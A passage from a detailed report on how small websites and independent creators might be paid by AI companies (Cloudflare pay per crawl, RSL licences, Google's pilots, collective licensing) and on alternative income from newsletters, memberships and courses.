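3. The crawler requests the cake recipe. Cloudflare replies with code 402 and a price, such as `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
4. If the operator accepts that price, the crawler asks again and adds `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`.
5. Cloudflare sends the page with code 200 and a line confirming the charge.
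6. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the operator and passes the earnings to the owner.

A crawler can save a step by stating its maximum price in its first request. If its limit is five cents and the page costs one cent, it pays one cent, but if the page costs ten cents, it gets a 402 response instead of the page.

If a site owner chooses "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no billing account, Cloudflare blocks the crawler and offers to sell it access. Cloudflare applies the site's other security rules first, so a crawler blocked by one of those rules never receives the offer. A site that charged Googlebot would lose its Google search listings unless Google agreed to pay.

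AI companies have little reason to pay for pages they can take for free, so selling access depends on blocking those that don't pay. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced blocking and paid access together in July 2026. Crawlers can still avoid paying if they successfully pose as human readers.

The price also doesn't specify what the buyer may do with the page. At launch, an owner could set only one price for the whole site, and Cloudflare put off the question of separate licences for training and search. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare let owners put licence terms in the 402 reply. Without such terms, a company that paid one cent might argue that it may keep the recipe, train on it and use it in any number of answers.

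### How a site states its terms

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a shared format for those terms. A group of web publishers and technology companies launched it in September 2025 and published version 1.0 that December. The owner writes a licence file and adds a line to robots.txt, beginning with `License:`, that gives the file's address. The main part of a file that sells grounding at one cent a fetch and refuses training could look like this:

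```
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
  <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
  <payment type="crawl">
    <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
  </payment>
</license>
```

The owner can instead ask for a payment per use, a subscription, a contribution or just attribution. A crawler whose operator accepts the terms can get a digital pass from a licence server, and the company that delivers the site's pages can block crawlers without one.

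If nobody checks for the pass, an RSL file only signals an opt-out and states a price. In the United States, an AI company whose crawler ignores the file doesn't necessarily owe that price, since the company never agreed to it. The file may be more useful in the European Union, as a machine-readable way to reserve the right to refuse text and data mining.

### Which AI companies pay

When Cloudflare announced pay per crawl, it did not name any AI company that had agreed to pay. The scheme was still in private beta in December 2025, and sites had to apply to join, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025). By then, Cloudflare had added a list that crawlers could use to find sites that charged for access.

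In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a shift to paying for use. PPC Land gives two reasons. More than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate went to pages that had not changed since the last visit, and a company might fetch a page once but cite it in thousands of answers. The first partners were Ceramic.ai and You.com, which are much smaller than Google or OpenAI. Ceramic pays when a page appears in its search results, and shows the owner the queries and extract involved. You.com lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, buy a premium page when they need it. Neither company's prices are public.

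On 30 September, Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced the beta of a new scheme in which AI companies report their own use of a site's pages and Cloudflare handles billing and payments. Creators can't check these reports against the site's server logs, because the logs don't show when an AI answers from a stored copy of a page.

Cloudflare is also testing a Monetization Gateway. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes its original form, which lets an owner charge for any page or dataset and receive stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The early users named in Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) include Ceramic and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. These and other early users sell access to AI models, data and software tools, which AI agents need more than content such as recipes. Only sellers based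 in the United States can apply.

Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The hints help OpenAI avoid unnecessary crawling, but they aren't a licence for the pages, and it is unclear whether the pages' owners get any of the money.

Large AI companies have been more willing to pay through schemes they run themselves than to pay prices set by websites. Microsoft and Google pay some publishers through their own schemes. More than 1,500 organisations backed RSL when version 1.0 came out, but no major AI company had agreed to pay the prices in its files. The buyers on TollBit's marketplace in 2025 were mostly smaller AI companies.

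### Schemes open to a small site

TollBit lets sites join for free and set their own prices, and charges its fee to the buyer. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit connected to the RSL standard, is also free to join and aims to negotiate for all its members at once. Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026 with Copilot, its AI assistant, as the first buyer. Microsoft worked out the terms with large publishers such as People Inc. and Condé Nast, but says the marketplace is for publishers of every size.

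Perplexity announced in August 2025 that it would give publishers 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, starting with a pool of $42.5 million. It bases payments on readers' visits, citations in answers and actions by its AI agent. If an average subscriber generated 200 of these a month, each would earn a site two cents from the publishers' $4 share, close to the 2.5 cents a site earns per visit at $25 per thousand visits. The first publishers to join were large ones, including CNN and Le Monde.

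Ad networks could also sell AI rights for their members. They already have contracts with thousands of small sites and have a way to pay them. But a contract to sell ad space doesn't normally include the right to license the articles, so each creator would have to agree.

Collecting societies offer another kind of group licence. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency has been working with authors' and publishers' societies to develop one for AI training. It is meant for people who can't negotiate alone, but those societies deal mainly with books, magazines and journals.

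| Scheme | Who can join | What it pays for | Known payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, pay per crawl | Sites on its network that apply for the beta | Each fetch, at the owner's price | No public figures |
| Cloudflare, Pay Per Use | Sites on its network, in beta | Each use that the buyer reports | No public figures |
| TollBit | Any site | Each fetch, at the owner's price | No reliable per-site figures |
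| RSL Collective | Any site | Whatever it can negotiate | None known |
| Microsoft | Sites that Microsoft accepts | Use in AI products | No public figures |
| Perplexity | Sites that Perplexity accepts | A share of subscription revenue | A $42.5 million pool, with no per-site figures |
| Google's AI contribution pilot | Sites that Google invites | "Significant" contribution to an answer | Under $1,000 in several months for smaller sites, over $1 million a year for one |
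| Ad networks | Members that meet the minimum traffic or revenue | Depends on any deal | No public figures |
| Collective licences | Mainly authors of books and articles | Training or copying within businesses | Little evidence for blogs |

Before joining any of these, a creator should check whether the agreement is exclusive, whether it covers training, and what happens to stored copies of their work when the agreement ends. An exclusive agreement that pays nothing would be worse than having no agreement, because it could stop the creator from accepting a better offer later.

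Large publishers have earned much more. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and Google's deal with Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Through one negotiation, the buyer gets a huge archive, a steady supply of new text and, in some cases, less risk of a lawsuit.

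Reddit's deal with Google is the most relevant to bloggers because it covers posts by unpaid users, hardly any of whom could have sold a post to Google themselves. The posts became valuable when Reddit could offer millions of them together.

### Google's AI contribution pilot

Google invites sites to join its pay-per-value AI licensing pilot and pays them through Search Console. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that participants see a monthly earnings figure but no explanation of how Google calculates it. Participants can leave at any time. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, many of them outside news, and small and mid-sized publishers have shown more interest than large ones.

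Google pays about 100 publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes its figures on their earnings. For several small and midsize sites, the payments equal less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Smaller sites have earned under $1,000 over several months. One publisher made $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months and said this was a small part of its business. Another, which joined early, earns more than $1 million a year.

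For a site that makes $2,500 a month from ads, 0.1% is $2.50. By the earlier estimate, the same site loses $348 a month to AI Overviews, so the payment would replace less than 1% of the loss. Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026) notes that Google applies payment thresholds. If the threshold were $100, as it is for AdSense, the site would wait more than three years for its first payment.

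A blogger may earn well under $1,000. If a site received $900 over six months and that equaled 0.1% of its ad revenue, it made $150,000 a month from ads. Some of the "small to midsize" sites in the pilot could therefore be much bigger than a one-person blog.

Google's help page, which Schwartz quotes, gives one reason for the low payments. Google pays when a page significantly influences what the model writes. It pays nothing if it uses the page only to confirm a fact, or links to the page after the model has written the answer. A blog could therefore appear as a source in thousands of Overviews, lose visits to them and receive no payment.

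Davies and Guaglione report that critics see the pilot as "a legal fig leaf", while Google calls it an early test of how to reward good content. It could be both, because payments made as part of a real test could also help Google show regulators and courts that it compensates websites. But a blogger can't negotiate the price or find out why it changed from one month to the next, and leaving the pilot doesn't by itself take the site's pages out of AI answers.

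### Google's separate programme for news

Google's News AI pilot is a different scheme, and most independent creators don't qualify for it. The pilot included 400 publications in October, up from just over 200 in June, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). Erickson writes in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that, under the pilot, Google pays for extra rights to news content and special ways of delivering it, and works with publishers on experimental AI features.

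In return, Google asks for broad rights over how it uses the publishers' content, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). A local news site that gets an offer should compare the fee with what those rights might be worth elsewhere. The news pilot's 400 publications and the contribution pilot's 100 publishers shouldn't be added together, and the 400 figure isn't evidence that Google pays that many websites for their part in AI Overviews.

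### How many fetches replace a visit

Suppose a creator has lost 200,000 visits that would have earned $25 per thousand, or $5,000 in total. At half a cent per fetch, AI companies would have to make a million paid fetches to replace that income, or five for every lost visit. At one cent, the price in Cloudflare's documentation example, they would have to make half a million.

Crawlers don't visit small sites nearly that often. At TollBit's rate of one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, a site with 100,000 human visits a month gets about 3,200 from AI bots. If the site were paid half a cent for every bot visit, it would earn $16 a month. To make up for the $348 it loses to Overviews, it would have to charge almost 11 cents a fetch, and the AI companies would probably fetch another site's recipe instead. Google, whose Overviews caused the loss, wouldn't pay.

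Agarwal and Sen's experiment offers a rough way to estimate a fair payment per answer. People made 0.25 fewer organic clicks per search when an Overview appeared. If each lost click is worth 2.5 cents, websites lose about $6.25 for every thousand Overviews. Split equally among eight cited sites, that is about 78 cents each. The true loss is probably lower, because many of those clicks would have gone to sites without ads. Creators can still compare this estimate with any pay-per-use offer, and it doesn't depend on how often a company chooses to crawl their sites.

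### Why one small site has little bargaining power

The most an AI company will pay for a page depends on how much worse its product would be without that page. A page that gives a common fact, such as a cake's baking time, is worth almost nothing to Google, because Google can write the same answer from other blogs or from its model's training.

Negotiation also costs money. If a licence for a blog is worth $30 a year, an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than several years of payments. An AI company might buy from small sites through an automatic scheme with standard terms, but it has no reason to negotiate with each owner.

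Sites with information that is hard to find elsewhere should do better. In *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that participants in Google's contribution pilot say subjects with devoted readers and less competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. This is a second-hand account from a few publishers, but it fits the theory. The same should hold for All About Berlin.

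Press Gazette reports that Google has said deals for "specialised, non-public" content are the most likely to last. Ad-funded creators earn money by making pages public, which also makes the pages hard to sell. A reviewer could, for example, publish only the verdict and offer the raw test data to AI companies, but readers may trust a review less if they can't see the measurements behind it.

### Measuring what a page contributed

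Better measurement could help small sites if they contribute more than they can now prove. In the simplest method, leave-one-out, a company produces an answer with all the pages, produces it again without one of them, and counts the drop in quality as that page's contribution. But when eight pages contain the same baking time, removing any one changes nothing, so all eight get zero credit even though the answer needs at least one of them.

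The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. It credits each page with its average improvement to the answer when the pages are added one at a time, across every possible order. With eight identical pages, each comes first in one-eighth of the orders and gets the credit in those, so each receives an eighth of the total.

| Pages given to the model | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
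| Only one has the baking time | 100% | 100% |
| Eight blogs have it | 0% each | 12.5% each |
| The original and three rewritten copies have it | 0% each | 25% each |

In the last row, three sites that rewrote a blogger's discovery would receive three-quarters of the payment. To prevent this, the company would have to work out who published first, but a crawler sometimes finds the copy before the original. A payment scheme that failed to detect the copying would give people another reason to rewrite other sites' pages.

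Calculating the Shapley value exactly also takes a lot of work. Eight pages can form 256 combinations, and the company would need to write and grade an answer for each. Twenty pages can form more than a million. Researchers reduce the work by testing a random sample of combinations to estimate each page's share. An estimate may be good enough for monthly payments, where small errors average out.

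It is harder to agree on what the model could have done with no pages at all. If the model learned the baking time in training, the pages add nothing to the answer, and both methods give every blogger zero, even though the bloggers may have supplied that knowledge for free. A fair measure would have to include their contribution to training, which nobody can measure well for a single page. Leave-one-out would mean retraining the whole model without that page. Researchers have faster estimates, but these become less reliable for very large models.

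ProRata, which runs its own AI answer engine, calculates how much each source contributed to an answer and promises publishers half of the revenue. This shows that a company can pay by contribution, though half of a small answer engine's revenue isn't much money. Creators also depend on the buyer's calculation. An independent auditor with access to the logs would help them more than a better formula that nobody outside the company can check.

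### Bargaining as a group

The main argument for the RSL Collective is that eight food blogs may be worth a lot to an AI company together, even if each adds nothing on its own, because the AI's answer gets worse if all eight withdraw. The collective models itself on ASCAP and BMI, American societies that each license music for more than a million songwriters, composers and publishers. A radio station buys one licence for a society's whole catalogue, and the society divides the money.

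Music societies have leverage over radio stations because stations need a licence to broadcast songs and listeners want particular ones. Bloggers have less leverage over AI companies, which may owe nothing for training if a court finds fair use, and few people asking about baking times care which blog the answer came from. A threat by bloggers to withdraw their recipes would work only if nearly everyone with a suitable recipe joined in, and those who didn't would still benefit from any better terms.

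Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who agree on a price can break the law even if each of them is tiny. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a music society's shared licence was not automatically illegal, partly because no songwriter could offer the whole catalogue alone and each remained free to make separate deals. A shared licence for web content could follow that example if it is non-exclusive. This would make it legally safer but give creators less bargaining power, because an AI company could sign separate deals with only the few members it needs.

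Even a successful group would have to divide the money among a very large number of sites. If it won $100 million a year and had a million members, an equal split would give each site $100 before costs. If it instead paid sites in proportion to their citations, and citations followed the pattern in Xu and colleagues' audit, the hundred most-cited sites would receive $57 million and the others would average $43 each. Both $100 and $43 are far less than the $4,176 a year ($348 a month) that the example site loses to Overviews.

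Bargaining as a group works better where there are fewer sellers and their work is harder to replace. Danish news publishers have bargained with technology companies through a single organisation since 2021, and Google can't easily find today's Danish news elsewhere. Food bloggers writing in English don't have that leverage, but a group of sites about one city or one rare hobby might.

### Payment set by law

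A government could instead make AI companies pay whether or not they want a deal. Many European countries already do something similar for private copying. They add a charge to devices such as phones and printers, and collecting societies distribute the money to authors.

In December 2025, a committee set up by an Indian government department proposed applying this idea to AI. Companies would get the right to train on any work they could lawfully access, and would pay royalties, probably as a share of revenue, once they sold the resulting product. A central body would collect and distribute the money. A blogger wouldn't need to negotiate, prove copying or persuade seven rivals to act together.

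The cost to a large company could be modest. Paying $4,176 a year to each of 100,000 sites like the one in the example would cost about $418 million, roughly 0.1% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. This is the strongest argument for a statutory payment. Small sites get so little now because each is replaceable, but a law could base the price on the harm they suffer together.

The biggest objection to the Indian proposal is that creators couldn't withhold their work from training. A novelist who would never sell at any price would get the same terms as a blogger who wants the money. AI companies object that they would be paying for uses that may be lawful without a licence. A payment for training alone also wouldn't cover grounding, which is the main cause of lost visits.

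Lawmakers would then have to decide who counts as a creator. If every page qualified, someone could publish a million AI-written recipes and claim payment for all of them. Rules that exclude such sites can easily exclude genuine small ones too. Canada's Online News Act, which led Google to agree to pay C$100 million a year, covers news businesses that regularly employ at least two journalists. Australia's news bargaining code generally requires annual revenue above A$150,000. A person who runs a local news site alone wouldn't qualify in Canada, and a food blogger wouldn't qualify in either country because both schemes cover only news.

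A company can also respond to a payment law by dropping the content. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 to avoid paying for it. An AI company could likewise drop links to small websites if the law required payment for links. If the law required payment for training instead, the company would lose little by leaving those sites out of future models, and the bloggers would get neither visits nor royalties from it.

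## Earning without the search visit

Licence fees replace little of the income most small sites have lost. Creators can also sell directly to their readers through newsletters, memberships or courses, or move their work to video platforms. A few people earn a lot in these ways, but the typical creator earns very little.

### What readers pay for newsletters

Newsletter writers usually send free emails to everyone who signs up and extra ones to those who pay. Companies such as Substack and Beehiiv send the emails and collect the payments. Substack takes 10% of subscription revenue, while Beehiiv charges a flat fee.

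*Newsletter market in 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Beehiiv's analysis of more than 2,500 newsletters on its platform. The median price is $10 a month or $100 a year, and at the median newsletter only 0.62% of subscribers pay.

The best newsletters convert a far larger share of their readers into paying subscribers. *What paid newsletter economics reveal about subscriber value* (Price, 2026) reports that the median rate in finance is 0.78%, but the top tenth convert 20%. A newsletter with a high rate can still earn little if its list is small. If ten of 50 subscribers pay $10 a month, the rate is also 20%, but the newsletter takes in $100 a month.

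Substack gives writers more hopeful figures. One of its guides puts the usual rate of conversion to paid subscriptions at 5% to 10%, and its *Going paid checklist* gives a range of 3% to 10%. Substack earns its cut only when writers charge, so it has a reason to encourage them. Even a bestseller can fall short of those rates. Amy Suto runs a newsletter about writing jobs. Suto reports more than 1,900 paying subscribers in *How to Get Paid Subscribers on Substack (What Converted My First 1,900)* and a total list of more than 80,000 in *Substack Pricing*, so about 2.4% pay.

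Rates are low partly because many subscribers barely read the newsletters they receive. Justin Gage, who writes the newsletter Technically, gained many free subscribers when Substack began recommending newsletters, but found that they rarely paid (Sacra's *Justin Gage, founder of Technically*). Pew Research Center (2026) found that three in ten Americans at least sometimes get news from newsletters, but that many don't read most of the newsletters they receive.

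### How many subscribers replace $2,000 a month

A creator who has lost $2,000 a month in advertising would need 240 subscribers paying $10 a month on Substack to replace it. Substack takes $1 of each payment. The payment company Stripe takes 2.9% plus 30 cents, and another 0.7% for recurring billing, according to Crystal in *Substack for Course Creators*. Stripe's fees come to 66 cents, so the creator keeps $8.34 of each payment.

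| Share of the list that pays | Where the rate comes from | List needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | Median on Beehiiv | 38,700 |
| 2.4% | Suto's bestseller | 10,000 |
| 5% | Low end of Substack's 5% to 10% | 4,800 |
| 10% | Substack's target | 2,400 |

The first row is the safest to plan with. A newsletter that gains 100 subscribers a week would take more than seven years to reach 38,700, and Owens writes in *What's a realistic conversion rate for paid newsletters?* that very few newsletters keep up even that pace.

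Paying subscribers also leave. Food and drink newsletters keep theirs longest, for almost 20 months on average, so a food blogger with 240 would have to replace about 12 a month to keep the same number. Newsletters about AI lose 13.33% a month, which would be 32 out of 240.

Travel bloggers face worse odds. *Paid newsletter revenue is climbing fast* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the median travel newsletter charges $7 a month and that one with 1,000 subscribers earns about $252 a year, which is three people paying $84 each. At that price and conversion rate, replacing $2,000 a month takes 348 paying subscribers and a list of about 116,000. Fernandez is a weak source, since Fernandez sells newsletter services and has AI write the newsletter, but the figure given for investing newsletters, over $2,700 a year, is consistent with the price and conversion rate that Price reports.

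A free newsletter can instead send readers back to pages with ads, but this earns little. If 10,000 people get four emails a month and 5% click each time, the site gains 2,000 visits a month, worth $50 at $25 in ad revenue per thousand visits.

Many creators get subscribers from search traffic, so signups may fall as that traffic does. It makes sense to start a subscriber list while search visitors are still coming.

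### The spread of incomes

Substack has more than 5 million paid subscriptions across more than 50,000 paid publications, according to Stripe. That is an average of about 100 subscriptions each, which would bring in $834 a month after fees if each subscriber paid $10 a month. Most publications probably earn less, because a few very large ones pull the average up. More than 50 make over $1 million a year (Kalau, 2026, *More than 50 newsletters on Substack are now earning over a million*). If their readers pay $100 a year, those 50 have at least 500,000 subscriptions, a tenth of the total.

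Advice on going paid comes mostly from people who succeeded at it, because writers who gave up at 30 subscribers rarely publish a guide. The same survivorship bias affects averages. The Blog Herald's *Is blogging still profitable?* (2026), drawing on Eb Gargano's survey, reports that bloggers who reach a full-time income take four years on average, and that the wait is getting longer. That average leaves out everyone who never reached a full-time income. The first payment comes much sooner, at a median of 66 days for newsletters launched in 2025, according to beehiiv's *The State of Newsletters 2026*.

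### Memberships and video

Patreon lets fans pay a creator every month, often for extra videos, podcasts or posts. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) studied official Patreon earnings for more than 100,000 creators in 2018, 2021 and 2024, using estimates where creators had hidden their income. When creators were grouped by the one social platform each used, median earnings were between $46 and $72 a month, even though the study excluded anyone who made $10 or less.

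Creators who relied on YouTube earned a median of $47 and a mean of $250, and three-quarters of them made $119 or less. Near the top, earnings across platforms roughly follow a power law in which about a tenth as many people make ten times the income. For every 100 creators who make over $1,000 a month, about ten make over $10,000. The top earners' share grew over the period on most platforms.

These figures cover only Patreon. The same people may earn much more from YouTube ads or sponsors, so the figures don't show that video pays poorly. But Strauss and colleagues expect ad and sponsor income to be at least as unequal, because it also depends on popularity.

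### Courses and products

A creator needs far fewer buyers for a course than for a newsletter to earn the same amount. Ten sales of a $200 course bring in $2,000 before fees, but the creator has to find ten new buyers every month to keep earning that. Courses suit a site that teaches a skill, such as bread baking, better than one that lists opening hours. Evidence on what independent creators earn from courses is much thinner than for newsletters, and some of the advice comes from companies that sell course software, including Ruzuku, which publishes Crystal's article.

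Fees on small products depend on where the fan buys. Patreon takes $1 plus payment processing fees from a $10 download sold on its website. If the fan buys in the iPhone app, Apple also takes 30%, which leaves the creator $6. Raising the app price to $14.50 leaves the creator $8.70, but the fan pays 45% more.

### Work that an answer cannot replace

Beehiiv's chief executive, Tyler Denk, told Tobitt that people pay more for "content they can't find anywhere else". Denk profits when newsletters charge readers, but his claim is plausible because few people will pay for a baking time that Google shows for free.

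Original testing only partly solves the problem, because AI answers can repeat the measurements a reviewer publishes. The reviewer has something to sell only if some results stay behind a paywall or readers trust the reviewer enough to want the whole review.

Writing with a personal voice is harder to summarise. Opinion pieces held up better than how-to articles in the AOP's study, but those figures come from large publishers and don't show that a recipe blogger would earn more by writing essays.

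### Writing so that AI answers cite the page

Other advice is for creators to keep their business as it is and try to get cited more often in AI answers. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO) and often promise up to 40% more visibility.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and traced that number to a 2024 experiment. In that experiment, researchers gave a language model five web pages and measured how much of the answer drew on each, giving more weight to text near the start. Adding quotations to one page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. But the researchers chose the pages in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether a search would have found them. The researchers also didn't count clicks.

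Later tests of the same kinds of rewriting were discouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested changes such as adding statistics or using a more authoritative tone, with about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. By Martinez's count, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject clearly helped, none of them for answering questions. The gains also shrank as more pages used the same method. Moving a page up the list of sources given to the model helped much more.

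Rewriting a page to attract citations can reduce the number it gets. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, an experiment that included the search step. Rewriting the body text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results, and they received 6% fewer citations.

A page's content can still affect which of two similar sources an AI model cites. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested this in 252,000 trials that gave six models pairs of product reviews with made-up brand names, differing in only one respect. All six strongly favoured the review that was on topic, gave a price, carried a recent date or came first in the list. Most also preferred reviews that backed their claims with evidence such as test results, which should help creators who do their own testing. Layout hardly mattered. Most models preferred confident wording to hedged wording, so a reviewer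 who admits doubts may lose citations.

The best evidence from working AI services comes from *What Drives AI Citations?*, for which Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same website, because heavily cited sites use these blocks more. Structured data, which labels a page's contents for machines, also made no clear difference.

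Within a website, pages that matched people's questions noticeably better (by one standard deviation) in the title or in one paragraph had about 14% to 16% more citations. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within websites, while how often and how high ChatGPT's own search returned a page explained 32%. Few of the pages that search found were in Google's top 50 for the same searches, so a good Google ranking doesn't guarantee a citation. The questions were about home internet and business software, and the numbers may differ for food or travel.

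A creator can reasonably put the reader's question in the title, answer it in a clear paragraph, and keep prices and dates current. These changes are cheap and also help human readers. These studies don't justify paying a consultant to add question blocks to every page.

### Whether more citations bring more money

Martinez found the evidence on traffic and sales to be the weakest in the field. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026), one of the few studies to measure visits, followed a website that had optimised some of its pages for AI answers. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages grew to 5.7 times their earlier level, but visits to the other pages also grew, to 3.5 times, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that optimisation multiplied visits by 1.82. The result was no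 longer statistically clear when they tested it against made-up starting dates (p = 0.16), so the gain may not be real.

Even a real gain of that size would be worth little. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits a month and 1% come from ChatGPT, a higher share than Chartbeat's figures suggest. Multiplying those 1,000 visits by 1.82 would add 820 visits, worth about $20 at $25 per thousand. The earlier example site loses $348 a month to AI Overviews, and doubling its visits from the links inside them would add $42 a month.

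The advice also suits ad-funded sites poorly, because a paragraph that fully answers a common question is easy for an AI system to cite but leaves the reader little reason to click. A software company may gain when an answer mentions it, but a food blogger earns money from display ads only when people visit the site.

### Depending on another company

A creator who leaves search for a platform still depends on a company that can change its terms. Patreon charges creators who joined after 4 August 2025 a standard 10% fee, while some older plans cost 5% or 8% (Patreon's *Creator fees FAQ*). It also required everyone still on its old billing system to switch by 1 November 2026 (Patreon's *A standard platform fee for new creators*). Apple takes another 30% when fans buy in the iPhone app, though Patreon explains that American fans can avoid this by paying on the web. Patreon itself brings creators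 few new fans, so they usually also need YouTube or another social platform.

Newsletter writers can leave a platform more easily than YouTubers can, because they can take their email list with them. The Ankler, a Hollywood trade newsletter with about 150,000 paid subscribers, moved its main operation off Substack in April 2026 to escape the 10% cut, according to The Blog Herald's *The Ankler didn't leave Substack for a bigger audience* (2026). A writer with a small audience may have the same reason to move. According to Crystal, Substack stops being the cheaper choice at about $990 a month in subscription revenue, and the creator with 240 subscribers takes in $2,400.

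### Readers and sites that lose out

When creators move their best work behind a paywall, most of their readers lose access to it. At Beehiiv's median rate of paid subscription, 994 of every 1,000 subscribers get only the free part. If All About Berlin charged for its guides, some of the new arrivals who need them most couldn't afford them, and might instead rely on an AI answer written from worse pages.

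Some sites have little to sell in any of these ways. A person who looks up a ferry time once a year has no reason to subscribe, and a site selling $10 guides to such visitors would need more than 200 new buyers every month to make $2,000. Carrie Forrest's old post on how to cut a banana earned money because Google sent it visitors who needed one fact, and those visitors are unlikely to pay for a membership or a course.
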